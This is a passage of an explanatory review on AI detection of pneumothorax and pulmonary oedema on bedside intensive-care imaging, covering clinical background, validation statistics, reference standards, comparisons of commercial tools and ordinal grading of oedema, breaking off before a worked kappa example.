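# AI detection of pneumothorax and pulmonary oedema in intensive care: required reliability, validation and ways it fails

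## Collapsed lungs, fluid-filled lungs and bedside imaging in intensive care

A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which lets the lung collapse. Pulmonary oedema is excess fluid in the lung tissue and air sacs. Both occur in intensive care, often in sedated patients who cannot report new pain or breathlessness, and staff look for them with a portable X-ray machine or an ultrasound probe. Researchers and companies have built software that flags images that seem to show either condition. How reliable the software must be depends partly on medical considerations and partly on which decisions hospital staff base on its flags.

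### How air gets in, and why a ventilator makes it dangerous

Two thin membranes, the pleurae, cover the lung and line the chest wall. In healthy people they lie together with a few millilitres of fluid between them, and the pressure in that space stays below atmospheric pressure for most of each breath. This suction holds the elastic lung open. If a hole forms in either membrane, air enters the space from the lung or from outside the body, and the lung shrinks away from the chest wall.

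In intensive care, treatment often causes the pneumothorax. A ventilator pushes air into the lungs under positive pressure, which can burst air sacs, an injury called barotrauma. *The Predictive Power of Barotrauma from the Macklin Effect in the ARDS Population* (Marabotti, Pelagatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the escaped air forces its way along the sheaths of the airways and blood vessels to the root of the lung and into the mediastinum, the compartment that holds the heart. From there it can break through into the pleural space. Diseased lungs are more vulnerable than healthy ones. When infection or fluid has closed off much of the lung, the small part that still takes air absorbs a disproportionate share of the ventilator's force. *Positive-Pressure Ventilation-induced Pneumothorax After Intubation*, a case report, gives this explanation for a pneumothorax that appeared within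 hours of the patient being put on a ventilator.

How often pneumothorax occurs depends heavily on which patients are counted. Marabotti and colleagues studied 225 patients with severe acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a lung injury in which inflamed vessels leak fluid into the lungs. They found a pneumothorax in 47, excluding cases that followed a procedure. *Incidence of Pneumothorax and Pneumomediastinum in 497 COVID-19 Patients with Moderate–Severe ARDS* reports only 9 among 276 patients on invasive ventilation. Marabotti's unit in Florence takes very sick patients from other hospitals, and those with air leaks had spent an average of 17 days on ventilation before the leak.

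Needle procedures are the other common cause of pneumothorax. *Point-of-Care Lung Ultrasound in the Intensive Care Unit* (Di Serafino, Dell’Aversano Orabona and colleagues, 2023) lists biopsies, catheters in the vein under the collarbone, and thoracentesis, the draining of fluid from around the lung. *Safety and efficacy of vacuum bottle plus catheter for drainage* gives a risk of about 2 to 6% for thoracentesis and as much as 38% for lung biopsy under CT guidance. Many of these pneumothoraces are small, cause no symptoms and heal by themselves.

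Some pneumothoraces become tension pneumothoraces, through a process that Sakai, Hiyama and colleagues (2020) describe in *Thoracic abnormal air collections in patients in the intensive care unit*. A hole in the lung acts as a one-way valve, so air keeps entering the pleural space and cannot leave. The lung on that side collapses, the rising pressure pushes the heart and great vessels towards the other side, and less blood returns to the heart. Unless someone lets the air out, the heart eventually stops. A ventilator speeds this up because each breath it delivers can force more air through the hole.

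Ventilated patients also cannot compensate for a tension pneumothorax in the way that people who breathe for themselves can. *Clinical manifestations of tension pneumothorax* (Roberts, Leigh-Smith and colleagues, 2014) reviews the animal experiments. Lightly sedated goats and sheep maintained their blood pressure by breathing harder and raising their heart rate, until shortly before they died from lack of oxygen. Anaesthetised pigs on a ventilator lost blood pressure rapidly once the air in the chest reached about 57% of total lung capacity.

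The human evidence is consistent with this. *Clinical Presentation of Patients With Tension Pneumothorax* (2015) gathered 183 published cases, 97 of them in patients on assisted ventilation. The odds of cardiac arrest were about 18 times higher in ventilated patients than in those breathing unassisted. Among ventilated patients whose blood pressure fell or whose heart stopped, 70% reached that point within minutes. Doctors are more likely to write up dramatic cases, so the direction of the difference between the groups is more reliable than its size.

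Roberts and colleagues cite estimates that tension pneumothorax affects 1 to 3% of adult intensive-care patients, but note that no valid figure exists. They also report that most authorities advise doctors to decompress the chest on suspicion, without waiting for an X-ray. X-ray software therefore has little to offer once a patient is collapsing. It could help earlier, for example by detecting a small pneumothorax on an X-ray ordered to check the position of a feeding tube.

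### Two ways for a lung to fill with fluid

In cardiogenic oedema, high pressure in the lung's blood vessels drives water into the tissue and then into the air sacs. The pressure rises when the left heart fails, for instance after a heart attack, and blood backs up into the lung's veins. Too much fluid in the circulation can also raise it. In ARDS, the vessel walls themselves leak. Causes include pneumonia, infection elsewhere, trauma, burns and inhaled stomach contents. Berry, Rehnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Lung Ultrasound in Critical Care*, report that ARDS affects 23% of ventilated intensive-care patients, with a mortality of about 45%.

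Treatment depends on the cause of the oedema. Doctors treat cardiogenic oedema by lowering the pressure with diuretics, which make the body shed fluid, and with drugs or procedures for the heart. No drug repairs the leak in ARDS. Care consists of ventilation, cautious use of fluids and treatment of whatever caused the injury, as Di Serafino and colleagues describe. A doctor who mistakes ARDS for heart failure may give diuretics and let an infection spread.

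An X-ray can suggest whether oedema is cardiogenic or due to ARDS, but it cannot settle the question. Cardiogenic oedema tends to come with a large heart, fluid around the lungs, and fine lines where the partitions of the lung have thickened, mostly in its lower parts. The white patches of ARDS are less affected by gravity and merge less, and air-filled airways often show up dark inside them. According to *Thoracic imaging in the intensive care unit*, readers correctly identified 87% of cases of oedema caused by high pressure but only 60% of those caused by leaking vessels. Software that reports only "oedema" leaves the treating doctor to work out the cause, which is harder than detecting the oedema.

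### The X-ray taken lying down

Most intensive care patients cannot stand, and moving them is risky, so a radiographer slides a detector plate behind the patient's back and takes the X-ray in bed with a portable machine. This supine radiograph is the most common X-ray examination in these units, but it is poor at detecting free air.

Air from a pneumothorax rises to the highest part of the chest. In an upright patient it gathers at the top and outer edge, where little else overlaps and the margin of the lung shows as a thin white line with no blood vessels beyond it. Sakai and colleagues cite a series of upright films in which 62 of 73 pneumothoraces lay there. When the patient lies flat, the highest part of the chest is the front. In a series of 68 pneumothoraces in intensive-care patients, 44% of the air collections lay at the front beside the heart, 29% lay under the lung, and only 13%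 lay at the top and outer edge, where most doctors learn to look.

The reader of a supine film often has to infer free air from indirect signs. The border of the heart may look unusually sharp, or the upper abdomen too dark. In the "deep sulcus sign", the groove between the diaphragm and the ribs is abnormally dark and extends far down towards the abdomen. These signs are subtle, and pneumonia or ARDS can erase the white line at the edge of a collapsed lung, because that line appears only where air-filled lung meets free air. Loose skin folded against the detector plate can produce an edge much like the margin of a collapsed lung, especially in old or emaciated patients. *Risk factors for the misdiagnosis of pneumothorax in the intensive care unit* found more initial misdiagnoses when the pneumothorax developed after the hours of peak physician staffing.

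Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags, and the miss rate is the share it does not. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) quotes sensitivities of 9 to 75% for pneumothorax on supine radiographs. The pooled sensitivity was 47% across nine studies in Cochrane's 2020 systematic review, *How accurate is chest ultrasonography compared to supine chest radiography*, and 48% across fifteen studies in *Chest ultrasound vs. Radiograph for pneumothorax diagnosis performed by emergency healthcare workers* (Bouillon-Minois, Burlet and colleagues, 2025). For upright films, Radiopaedia, a reference site for radiologists, gives a sensitivity of up to 92%.

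The two reviews do not show that supine films miss half of all dangerous pneumothoraces. Nearly all the patients were injured people in emergency departments, and the studies mainly used CT as the reference standard, against which a test's accuracy is judged. CT finds slivers of air that may never need a drain. Of the pneumothoraces whose size Bouillon-Minois and colleagues could establish, 37% were less than 10 millimetres across.

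The choice of reference standard can greatly change the measured sensitivity. In Wang and colleagues' test, ordinary radiology reports on supine films reached a sensitivity of 91%, about twice the pooled figure. The reference standard was a physician panel's markings on the same X-rays, so a pneumothorax that no physician could see on the film counted as absent. The higher figure therefore does not necessarily mean that the radiologists in Taiwan were twice as good. The same applies to software. A sensitivity of 90% against human readings of the film measures agreement with those readers and excludes the cases they missed.

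### CT and ultrasound

CT shows the chest in slices and resolves most doubts about free air. But the scanner is in another department, and moving a patient who depends on a ventilator and several infusions is hazardous.

Ultrasound can be done at the bedside. Air blocks the sound waves, so the operator sees little of the lung itself and relies on movement and artefacts at its surface. Normally that surface slides against the chest wall with each breath. If a layer of air separates the two, this lung sliding disappears. The "lung point", where sliding lung meets still lung, is strong evidence of a pneumothorax. Oedema produces B-lines, bright vertical streaks that start at the lung surface. Berry and colleagues treat three or more between two ribs as abnormal. They also warn that sliding can disappear without a pneumothorax, for instance in severe emphysema, in densely consolidated lung, or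 when the breathing tube has gone in too far and ventilates only one side.

Cochrane's pooled sensitivity for ultrasound was 91%, but the later review by Bouillon-Minois and colleagues put it at 79%, with individual studies ranging from 21 to 98%. Detection may be harder still in intensive care. *Lung ultrasound in a tertiary intensive care unit population* compared ultrasound with CT in 79 critically ill patients in the Netherlands and found a sensitivity of 59% for pneumothorax, with a wide confidence interval (33 to 82%) because there were few cases. For the B-line pattern, the same study found a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity (the share of people without the condition whom a test does not flag) of 69%, far below the 97% and 95% that Di Serafino and colleagues quote from earlier literature. These figures are relevant to AI because software that interprets ultrasound relies on the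 same kind of scan.

### Counting errors on 1,000 images

Detection software typically gives each image a score and flags those that score above an operating threshold, which the manufacturer usually chooses. Wang and colleagues built two such systems for supine films and tested them on 1,071 images. One shades the suspected air pixel by pixel (segmentation) and the other draws boxes around it (detection). The table applies the systems' measured sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 films, 30 of which show a pneumothorax. This 3% prevalence is the top of the range that Wang and colleagues cite for everyday practice.

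| | Segmentation system | Detection system |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 92.6% | 68.7% |
| Specificity | 92.6% | 99.1% |
| Pneumothoraces flagged | 28 | 21 |
| Pneumothoraces missed | 2 | 9 |
| False alarms | 72 | 9 |
| Films rightly left unflagged | 898 | 961 |
| Positive predictive value | 28% | 70% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.8% | 99.1% |

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged films that actually show a pneumothorax. For the segmentation system it is 28%. The same system's value was 58% in Wang and colleagues' test set because nearly 12% of those films showed a pneumothorax. When there are fewer true cases, the same specificity produces more false alarms for each true detection. A predictive value from a study with many cases is therefore a poor guide to the value on an ordinary ward.

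The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged films that are truly clear, misleads in the opposite direction by making the systems look safer than they are. Both score above 99%, yet the detection system misses nearly a third of the pneumothoraces. Software that never flagged anything would score 97% on these 1,000 films.

Developers often summarise a system's performance as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random true case gets a higher score than a random non-case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. The segmentation system had an AUC of 0.98 and the detection system 0.94. These values are close, but the table shows that you can't tell much from them about missed cases, which depend on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. Wang and colleagues set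 theirs with Youden's index, which picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. This gives a percentage point of missed cases the same weight as a percentage point of false alarms, though there is no medical reason to think the two are equally bad.

### What the software may be allowed to do

The harm from a miss depends on who else looks at the film. A triage tool only moves suspicious images up the reading queue. If it misses a pneumothorax, a radiologist still reads the film, perhaps somewhat later because flagged films are read first. Wang and colleagues also suggest sending the alert straight to the treating clinician. That could save time, but clinicians busy at the bedside would then have to deal with the 72 false alarms.

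A reading aid shows its marks or scores while the clinician interprets the image, so errors in the final reading depend on both. The clinician may catch a finding the software missed, or may see no mark, feel reassured and stop searching.

The most ambitious use is to let software clear images without a human reading them. The segmentation system would clear 900 of the 1,000 films, including two with a pneumothorax that nobody would look for until the patient got worse or had another X-ray. A film without a pneumothorax may still be abnormal. *Bedside lung ultrasound versus chest CT in critically ill patients* (Trifi, Galai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 200 paired examinations of intensive-care patients in respiratory distress, and CT showed consolidated lung in 60.5% and fluid around the lungs in 42.5%. Software that cleared such patients' X-rays unread would have to recognise everything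 a radiologist might have acted on, and it could clear few films in a unit like that one.

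## How software finds a pneumothorax on a bedside X-ray, and which ones it misses

Software that detects pneumothorax first checks the image and shrinks it. A neural network then gives the image a score, and if the score exceeds a threshold, the software marks the suspicious area. The software can miss a pneumothorax at any of these stages. Most of the missed ones are small, and many lie at the bottom of the chest.

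### From the film to a flag

The first check establishes that the image is a frontal chest X-ray. This can be difficult because the image file often doesn't record the view or even the body part. Taylor, Mielke and Mongan (2018) describe an early detector from San Francisco in *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays*. They used a separate network to pick out frontal views and accepted only images that it scored above 0.8. A film can pass such a check and still be unsuitable if the radiographer has cut off the outer corners where the diaphragm meets the ribs, which no later stage can recover. *Demystifying the persistent pneumothorax*, an imaging review, advises including these corners in every supine film taken to look for free air, since air can collect there.

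Next, the software usually shrinks the image. The films in Wang and colleagues' test set averaged 7.5 million pixels. Taylor and colleagues shrank theirs to 512 by 512, about 260,000 pixels. Many image-recognition networks use 256 by 256 or less, but at that size even the San Francisco radiologists had trouble seeing the pneumothoraces. Taylor and colleagues suspected that lost detail explained some, but not all, of the small pneumothoraces their software missed.

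The reduced image goes into a convolutional neural network, a program that passes small numerical filters over the picture in many layers. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later ones combine these into larger patterns. During training, software compares the network's output for each X-ray with a label and adjusts the filters slightly to shrink the difference. Taylor and colleagues began with networks already trained on everyday photographs, because networks that started from random values did poorly.

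The last layer produces a score between 0 and 1, which can badly mislead a clinician who treats it as a probability. Taylor and colleagues trained on equal numbers of films with and without pneumothorax, because a natural mix would have contained too few cases. At best, a score of 0.8 from such a network means odds of 4 to 1 in a population where half of all films show a pneumothorax. On a ward where 3% of films do, the same evidence gives odds of 4 × 3/97, or a chance of about 11%. A manufacturer can correct for this, but a clinician cannot tell from the score whether it has done so.

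The software then flags any film whose score reaches the operating threshold. Taylor and colleagues kept two networks that balanced missed cases and false alarms differently. The one with the higher AUC missed 3 of 24 large pneumothoraces and raised 41 false alarms on 1,352 films without a pneumothorax. The other caught all 24 but raised 113 false alarms.

### Scoring a film and outlining the air

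A classification network gives one score for the whole film, while a segmentation network scores every pixel. The usual segmentation design, U-Net, compresses the image to extract broad patterns and then expands it. Direct links carry fine detail from the compressing half to the expanding half, which helps when the only visible sign of a pneumothorax is a faint line.

Aranibar Roque and Sebastian (2025), in *Chest X-ray Pneumothorax Segmentation*, describe two cut-offs for turning pixel scores into an outline. The first is the score a pixel needs to count as free air. The second is a minimum patch size. The software deletes smaller patches as probable noise, and can delete a small pneumothorax too. In their tuning, the best results came from a pixel cut-off of only 0.05 and no deletion.

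Researchers usually grade an outline with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the predicted area A and the true area B, divided by the sum of the two areas:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

If the area marked by the software and the reference area each cover 100 pixels and share 80, the Dice coefficient is 0.8. Aranibar Roque and Sebastian's network scored 0.82 on 498 films from three Shanghai hospitals. It missed 26% of the pixels that showed free air, yet classified 98% of all pixels correctly because most of any film is background. Every film showed a pneumothorax, so the test could not measure how often the network would flag a patient without one.

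Both of Wang and colleagues' systems first classify the film, then locate the air only on films that score above a threshold. The second stage has its own threshold, so a pneumothorax can be missed at either stage. The researchers calculated the Dice coefficient, which measures how accurately a system outlines the air, only for cases the system had caught, so missed cases could not lower it. The detection system scored 0.76 and the segmentation system 0.68, although the detection system missed far more pneumothoraces. A high Dice coefficient calculated this way is therefore no evidence that a system detects pneumothoraces well.

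The display varies by product. Lunit Insight CXR, a Korean tool, colours the suspicious area, names the finding and adds a likelihood from 1 to 100%. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* describes hChestXR, a Turkish tool that draws a coloured box with a confidence score from 1 to 100.

### What the labels do to training

Training requires thousands of labelled films, and the easiest labels to obtain come from reports radiologists have already written. A text-mining program searches each report for mentions of pneumothorax and labels the film accordingly. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) published more than 112,000 films labelled this way. Taylor and colleagues cite a check in which the pneumothorax labels agreed with a radiologist's review of the films only about 60% of the time.

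Wrong labels in the training data push a network towards wrong answers, and when they occur in the test data, they make some correct answers count as errors. On the NIH films, sensitivity fell from 55% to 49% for Taylor and colleagues' more sensitive network and from 45% to 28% for their other one. Some of the drop may be a real loss of performance, some may come from wrong labels, and some from a different mix of pneumothorax sizes, which the NIH labels do not record. A label for the whole film also doesn't show where the pneumothorax is, so a network can get the right answer by detecting something that often accompanies one, such as a chest drain.

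Labelling by hand avoids much of this, but the labels then depend on the choices of the people who make them. In San Francisco, six radiologists re-read all 13,292 films and graded the pneumothorax on each side by size. Taylor and colleagues wanted a tool for emergencies, so they left small pneumothoraces out of the training and counted traces of air as negative. The more sensitive network found 81% of moderate pneumothoraces and 39% of small ones, at least partly because of these choices.

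On supine films, many pneumothoraces have no clear edge to trace. If annotators outline only the ones that do, the training set will contain mostly easy cases. In Wang and colleagues' study, doctors therefore divided each film into a grid of 100 squares and drew a box around the suspected air in each square. Wang and colleagues note that an earlier group had excluded films whose only evidence was a supine sign such as the deep sulcus, which leaves a network trained on that collection with no examples of those signs to learn from.

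### The Tokyo study

Most of these developers judged their software against human readings of the film. Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, used CT instead and measured every air pocket. They tested CXR-AID, a Fujifilm product that the University of Tokyo Hospital has used since April 2023. They searched two years of records for emergency and intensive-care patients who had a supine film and a CT scan within six hours of each other. The median gap for patients with a pneumothorax was 52 minutes. They counted each side of the chest separately, which gave 114 sides with a pneumothorax and 340 without.

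CXR-AID's heatmap marks suspected nodules, consolidation and pneumothorax in the same way, without labelling which is which. An intensivist and a radiologist therefore had to use the CT to decide whether a coloured patch counted as a pneumothorax alarm. They recorded a false alarm only when they judged the software had mistaken something else for a pneumothorax. A doctor at the bedside has to interpret the patches without the CT.

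The software's sensitivity was 61.0% (95% confidence interval 50.6 to 70.4%) and its specificity 94.3%. The raw count was 76 of 114, or 67%, but the published sensitivity corrects for some patients having contributed several films. Size affected sensitivity most. Sensitivity was 97.4% when the largest air pocket measured more than 35 millimetres on CT and 44.9% when it was smaller. The median pocket was 35 millimetres deep among the pneumothoraces the software detected and 13 millimetres among those it missed.

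The 35-millimetre boundary comes from trauma care, where one study found that doctors could safely watch pneumothoraces up to that size without inserting a drain. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that, when a patient is too unstable to travel to the scanner, the software might help rule out a pneumothorax that needs a drain. The idea is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it.

The confidence interval for sensitivity to large pockets of air is 83.6 to 99.6%, so the true miss rate could be as high as one in six. Only about a quarter of the patients with a pneumothorax had injuries. A ventilator can enlarge a pocket that was safe to monitor without treatment an hour earlier.

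The software missed only one large pneumothorax, a walled-off pocket 38 millimetres deep next to a dense patch of lung. The heatmap covered the area but did not separate the air from the patch. Nakamura and colleagues also excluded 22 sides where doctors had inserted a drain between the film and the CT scan. Those were probably among the larger pneumothoraces, so including them might have raised the overall sensitivity.

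The software also missed pneumothoraces more often when the patient was slightly rotated, so that the spine overlapped the inner end of a collarbone on the X-ray. It detected 7 of the 15 pneumothoraces in these cases and 69 of the other 99. After adjusting for the amount of air and other factors, rotation cut the odds of detection by 84%, though with so few cases the true reduction could lie anywhere between 32% and 96%. Chronic lung disease roughly tripled the odds of detection, possibly because a stiff lung keeps a clearer edge.

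Skin folds caused 10 of the 19 false alarms. Bullae (the large air spaces of emphysema) caused 4, external medical devices 2, air under the skin 2, and the after-effects of chest surgery 1. *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part I)* points out that the line of a skin fold continues outside the chest, so a doctor can often tell it from a pneumothorax by following the line.

### Why air at the base is hard to detect

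Nakamura and colleagues divided each lung at the hilum, where the airways and vessels enter. Sensitivity was 69.5% for air above that level and 37.5% for air below it. The difference arises because the surface of a collapsed lung shows up as a thin white line only where the X-ray beam runs along it, as it does at the top and outer side of the chest. A layer of air in front of the lung lies across the beam, so it produces no such line. The blood vessels of the lung behind it remain visible, and the film looks only a little darker there.

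In a patient lying flat, air collects first in the angle between the heart and the diaphragm, according to *Occult pneumothorax, revisited*. As the volume grows, air spreads under the lung and up the front of the chest, then reaches the side and top. Sakai and colleagues list other signs of air under the lung besides the deep sulcus and the dark upper abdomen, including an unusually sharp diaphragm, a second contour that looks like another diaphragm, and a crisp outline of the large vein that enters the heart from below. Most of these signs are changes in structures that appear on every film, so a reader or a network has to distinguish abnormal sharpness or darkness from normal variation. This is harder because exposure and positioning vary from one bedside film to the next.

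The Tokyo measurements fit this account. Each extra 10 millimetres of air multiplied the odds of detection by 4.3 at the top of the lung but by only 1.3 at the base. On one film that Nakamura and colleagues reproduce, the software marked the upper part of a pneumothorax, where the rim of air at the top was 5 millimetres deep, but not the lower part, where the air measured 64 millimetres.

The software still flagged that patient's pneumothorax, however, and most cases were like this. Of the 114 pneumothoraces, 101 extended above the hilum, so weak detection at the base mattered most for the other 13. This is consistent with the older series in which only 13% of air collections lay at the top and outer edge, because Nakamura and colleagues' upper zone also includes air at the front of the chest.

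Software can sometimes detect a pneumothorax that shows at the base. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes one example, chosen as an illustration, of a supine film with a deep sulcus sign. Junior radiographers found nothing on the film and most other readers were unsure, but every group was confident of the pneumothorax with Lunit's output beside it.

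### Residents and specialists with the heatmap

Nakamura and colleagues also asked three residents and three specialists in intensive care to read the films. Each doctor recorded a verdict without help, then immediately saw the heatmap and recorded a final verdict.

| | Residents alone | Residents with heatmap | Specialists alone | Specialists with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all sizes | 46.8% | 57.3% | 65.6% | 68.0% |
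| Sensitivity, over 35 mm | 71.4% | 88.9% | 94.4% | 97.2% |
| Specificity | 96.7% | 96.2% | 90.9% | 95.6% |

With the software's help, the residents found more pneumothoraces and the specialists raised fewer false alarms. The specialists' small gains in sensitivity could be due to chance. Neither group improved significantly at detecting pockets of 35 millimetres or less, of which the software itself missed more than half.

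Even with the heatmap, the residents missed 11% of the large pneumothoraces, while the software alone missed under 3%. The doctors read different selections of films, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the residents sometimes dismissed a correct mark or mistook it for one of the other findings that CXR-AID colours. The specialists probably improved because they dismissed a suspected pneumothorax when no colour appeared. This did no measurable harm here, but it is risky because the software misses so many small pneumothoraces.

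Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern with 18 readers in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, who read 125 films twice, a month apart. The software raised the AUC of junior radiographers from 0.61 to 0.84 and that of qualified radiologists from 0.91 to 0.93. The software alone had an AUC of 0.965, higher than any group of readers using it. The researchers deliberately included many films with pneumothoraces and skin folds. The reference standard was one experienced radiologist's judgement, based on other scans and records. Neither study tracked patient outcomes.

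### Differences between products

Products differ widely on the same films. Carey (2025), in *U.K. group evaluates CE-marked AI tools for pneumothorax accuracy*, previewed a comparison of nine tools that Katrina Nash of Oxford University Hospitals and colleagues presented at a radiology congress in December 2025. On 394 chest X-rays, with two radiologists and an arbitrator setting the reference standard, sensitivity ranged from 54.3 to 92.5%. Accuracy, the share of all films classified correctly, varied less, from 79.5 to 93.9%. The lowest specificity was about 80%. The vendors could supply scores for different thresholds, so some of the spread may come from threshold settings rather than the underlying networks.

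A comparison from Ankara shows how much a default setting can matter. In *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues (2026) ran two unnamed commercial tools on 1,707 films, about a fifth of them portable. Tool A found 12 of 20 visible pneumothoraces (60%) and raised 20 false alarms. Tool B found 17 (85%) and raised 383, or about 73 additional false alarms for each additional pneumothorax. Its positive predictive value was 4%, against 38% for tool A. The difference in false alarms is too large to be due to chance, though with only 20 cases the difference in sensitivity could be. A higher threshold might have made tool B usable, but the researchers could not adjust the thresholds of both tools, so they left both at their defaults.

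hChestXR did better in Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*. At its fixed threshold of 0.50 it found 19 of 21 visible pneumothoraces among 940 patients in Turkey and Bulgaria, with a specificity of 98%. Slightly more than half of its pneumothorax flags were false. The result says little about intensive care. One hospital in Izmir supplied 17 of the 21 cases, and the researchers excluded patients who had surgery or moved to intensive care between the film and the CT scan.

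Products also differed widely in 2023. *Commercially Available Chest Radiograph AI Tools for Detecting Airspace Disease* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) compared four tools on films from 2,040 patients at four Danish hospitals. Sensitivity for pneumothorax ranged from 63 to 90%, and the tools did worse on small pneumothoraces. RSNA's press release on the study, *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-ray* (2023), gives positive predictive values of 56 to 86% for the tools and 96% for radiologists. Specificity was lowest on films taken from front to back, as bedside films are. All four tools labelled the same skin fold a pneumothorax. Vendors have had several years to improve these products, but skin folds were still the main cause of false alarms in Tokyo.

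Wang and colleagues' systems for supine films date from the same year. The segmentation system found every large pneumothorax, 97% of medium ones and 83% of small ones. The detection system found 95%, 76% and 41%. "Small" here means the bottom third by area among pneumothoraces that doctors could see on the film, which may partly explain why these results look far better than Tokyo's. The specificity may not hold in intensive care, because the test films without a pneumothorax all came from the emergency department, where fewer patients have the tubes and diseased lungs that complicate intensive-care films. *Clinical and Economic Evaluation of a Real-Time Chest X-Ray...* (2025) describes plans for a randomised trial of the pneumothorax software, together with programs that check the position of breathing and feeding tubes.

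### How a CT reference changes the sensitivity

Some of the spread between studies comes from the reference standard and not from the software.

| Study and tool | What counted as a pneumothorax | Cases | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues, CXR-AID | Any free air on CT | 114 | 61% |
| Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues, tool A | Free air on CT that radiologists could also find on the film | 20 | 60% |
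| Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues, tool B | As for tool A | 20 | 85% |
| Basar and colleagues, hChestXR | As for tool A | 21 | 90% |
| Plesner and colleagues, four tools | Radiologists' reading, with earlier and later imaging to hand | 78 | 63–90% |
| Wang and colleagues, segmentation system | Doctors' markings on the film alone | 126 | 93% |
| Wang and colleagues, detection system | Doctors' markings on the film alone | 126 | 69% |

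In Ankara, CT showed 26 pneumothoraces, but radiologists could not find 6 of them on the film because there was too little air. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues left those 6 out when calculating sensitivity. If both tools missed all 6, sensitivity against CT alone would be 46% for tool A and 65% for tool B, instead of 60% and 85%. The same paper cites a Korean study of chest abnormalities in general, in which one algorithm's sensitivity was 69.6% against CT and 82.7% against what readers could see on the film.

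When the Ankara radiologists judged what was visible on the X-ray, they knew from the CT where the air was, and people who know where to look will find faint traces they would otherwise miss. This makes the reference standard stricter than an ordinary reading of the X-ray, so the published sensitivities may be somewhat low. Studies that require CT also over-represent patients who are sicker or harder to diagnose, because those are the patients doctors order scans for.

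Sensitivity against CT is the relevant figure for a hospital that wants to know how often the software will miss a pneumothorax, even though no reader could detect some of the missed cases on the X-ray.

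## How software grades pulmonary oedema on a bedside X-ray

Oedema is a matter of degree, unlike a pneumothorax, which is either present or not, even when nobody can see it on the film. Lungs always hold some water outside their blood vessels, so doctors want to know whether there is too much, how much there is, and whether it has increased since yesterday. Software for oedema therefore often gives a grade, and its developers have to decide whose grades to treat as correct.

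Trained readers often disagree about bedside X-rays. In *Agreement between chest radiograph and computed tomography* (Caldonazzo, Herpe and colleagues, 2026), two intensivists in Poitiers independently read films of 277 ventilated patients, assessing each quarter of the lungs. One saw shadows in all four quarters in 135 patients, the other in 78.

Oedema fluid in the air sacs makes the lung look white on an X-ray, but so do pneumonia, collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) and a pleural effusion, which spreads out behind the lung when the patient lies flat. *PCXR-Copilot* (2026) describes an oedema index that is the average brightness inside the outlined lungs. Any of these conditions could raise it, and so could a change in exposure, because the version the developers tried on adult films did not correct for exposure settings.

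### From congested vessels to flooded air sacs

*Dataset for Detection and Segmentation of the Radiographic Features of Pulmonary Edema*, a public collection of 1,000 annotated chest X-rays, uses four grades: no oedema, vascular congestion, interstitial oedema and alveolar oedema. The grades follow the order in which oedema usually develops as pressure rises in the lung's blood vessels.

In vascular congestion, the vessels are overfull but little fluid has escaped. On an upright film, the vessels in the upper lung widen, which radiologists call cephalization. This sign loses much of its value in a patient lying flat, because gravity no longer keeps the upper vessels narrow. In interstitial oedema, fluid collects in the tissue between the air sacs. It thickens the partitions of the lung, which show as fine "Kerley lines", and forms blurred cuffs around the airways. In alveolar oedema, fluid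 fills the air sacs and produces white patches, sometimes spreading from the centre of the chest in the shape of a bat's wings. ARDS need not follow this sequence, because vessels can leak fluid into the air sacs without first becoming congested.

The lower grades are the hardest to tell apart. *A deep learning model enables accurate prediction and quantification of pulmonary edema* (Schulz, Rasch and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier network developed with 369,071 X-rays. That network separated interstitial oedema from no oedema with an AUC of 0.88, but from vascular congestion with an AUC of only 0.69. Congestion is still difficult for newer networks. In a comparison in *Med-AR* (2026), ten networks scored 0.57 to 0.74 for vascular congestion, but 0.79 to 0.97 for recognising a catheter in the pulmonary artery.

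### How a network learns an ordered scale

Radiologists at University Hospital Aachen in Germany grade findings on bedside films from intensive care as none, questionable, mild, moderate or severe. If a developer treated these grades as unrelated categories, training would penalise the network equally for calling a clear lung "severe" and for calling it "questionable". Wienholt, Hermans and colleagues (2024) used the Aachen films in *An Ordinal Regression Framework for a Deep Learning Based Severity Assessment* to compare ways of building the order of the grades into training.

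One method encodes each grade as four digits. "None" is 0000, "questionable" 1000, "mild" 1100, "moderate" 1110 and "severe" 1111. Neighbouring grades differ in one digit, but "none" and "severe" differ in all four, so training penalises larger mistakes more heavily. No method was best throughout, because the ranking depended on the network's design and on how heavily the researchers penalised large mistakes when scoring the results.

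A related method estimates one boundary at a time. Suppose a network estimates a 90% chance that a film is above "none", an 80% chance that it is above "questionable" if it is above "none", and a 30% chance that it is above "mild" if it is above "questionable". Multiplying these in sequence gives overall chances of 90%, 72% and 22% for the three boundaries. Only the first two exceed 50%, so the network grades the film "mild". The multiplication also prevents contradictions, such as a film that is more likely to be above "mild" than above "none".

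### Weighted kappa

Accuracy counts only exactly right grades and ignores the size of the errors. It also rewards lucky guesses when one grade is common. Researchers therefore usually report weighted kappa. It compares the disagreement between software and radiologist with the disagreement to expect if the two graded independently, each using every grade as often as they actually did:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

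A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With linear weights, a one-grade error counts as 1 and a two-grade error as 2, while with quadratic weights they count as 1 and 4.

In the invented example below, two programs grade the same 100 films. The rows show the radiologist's grades and the columns show the programs'.

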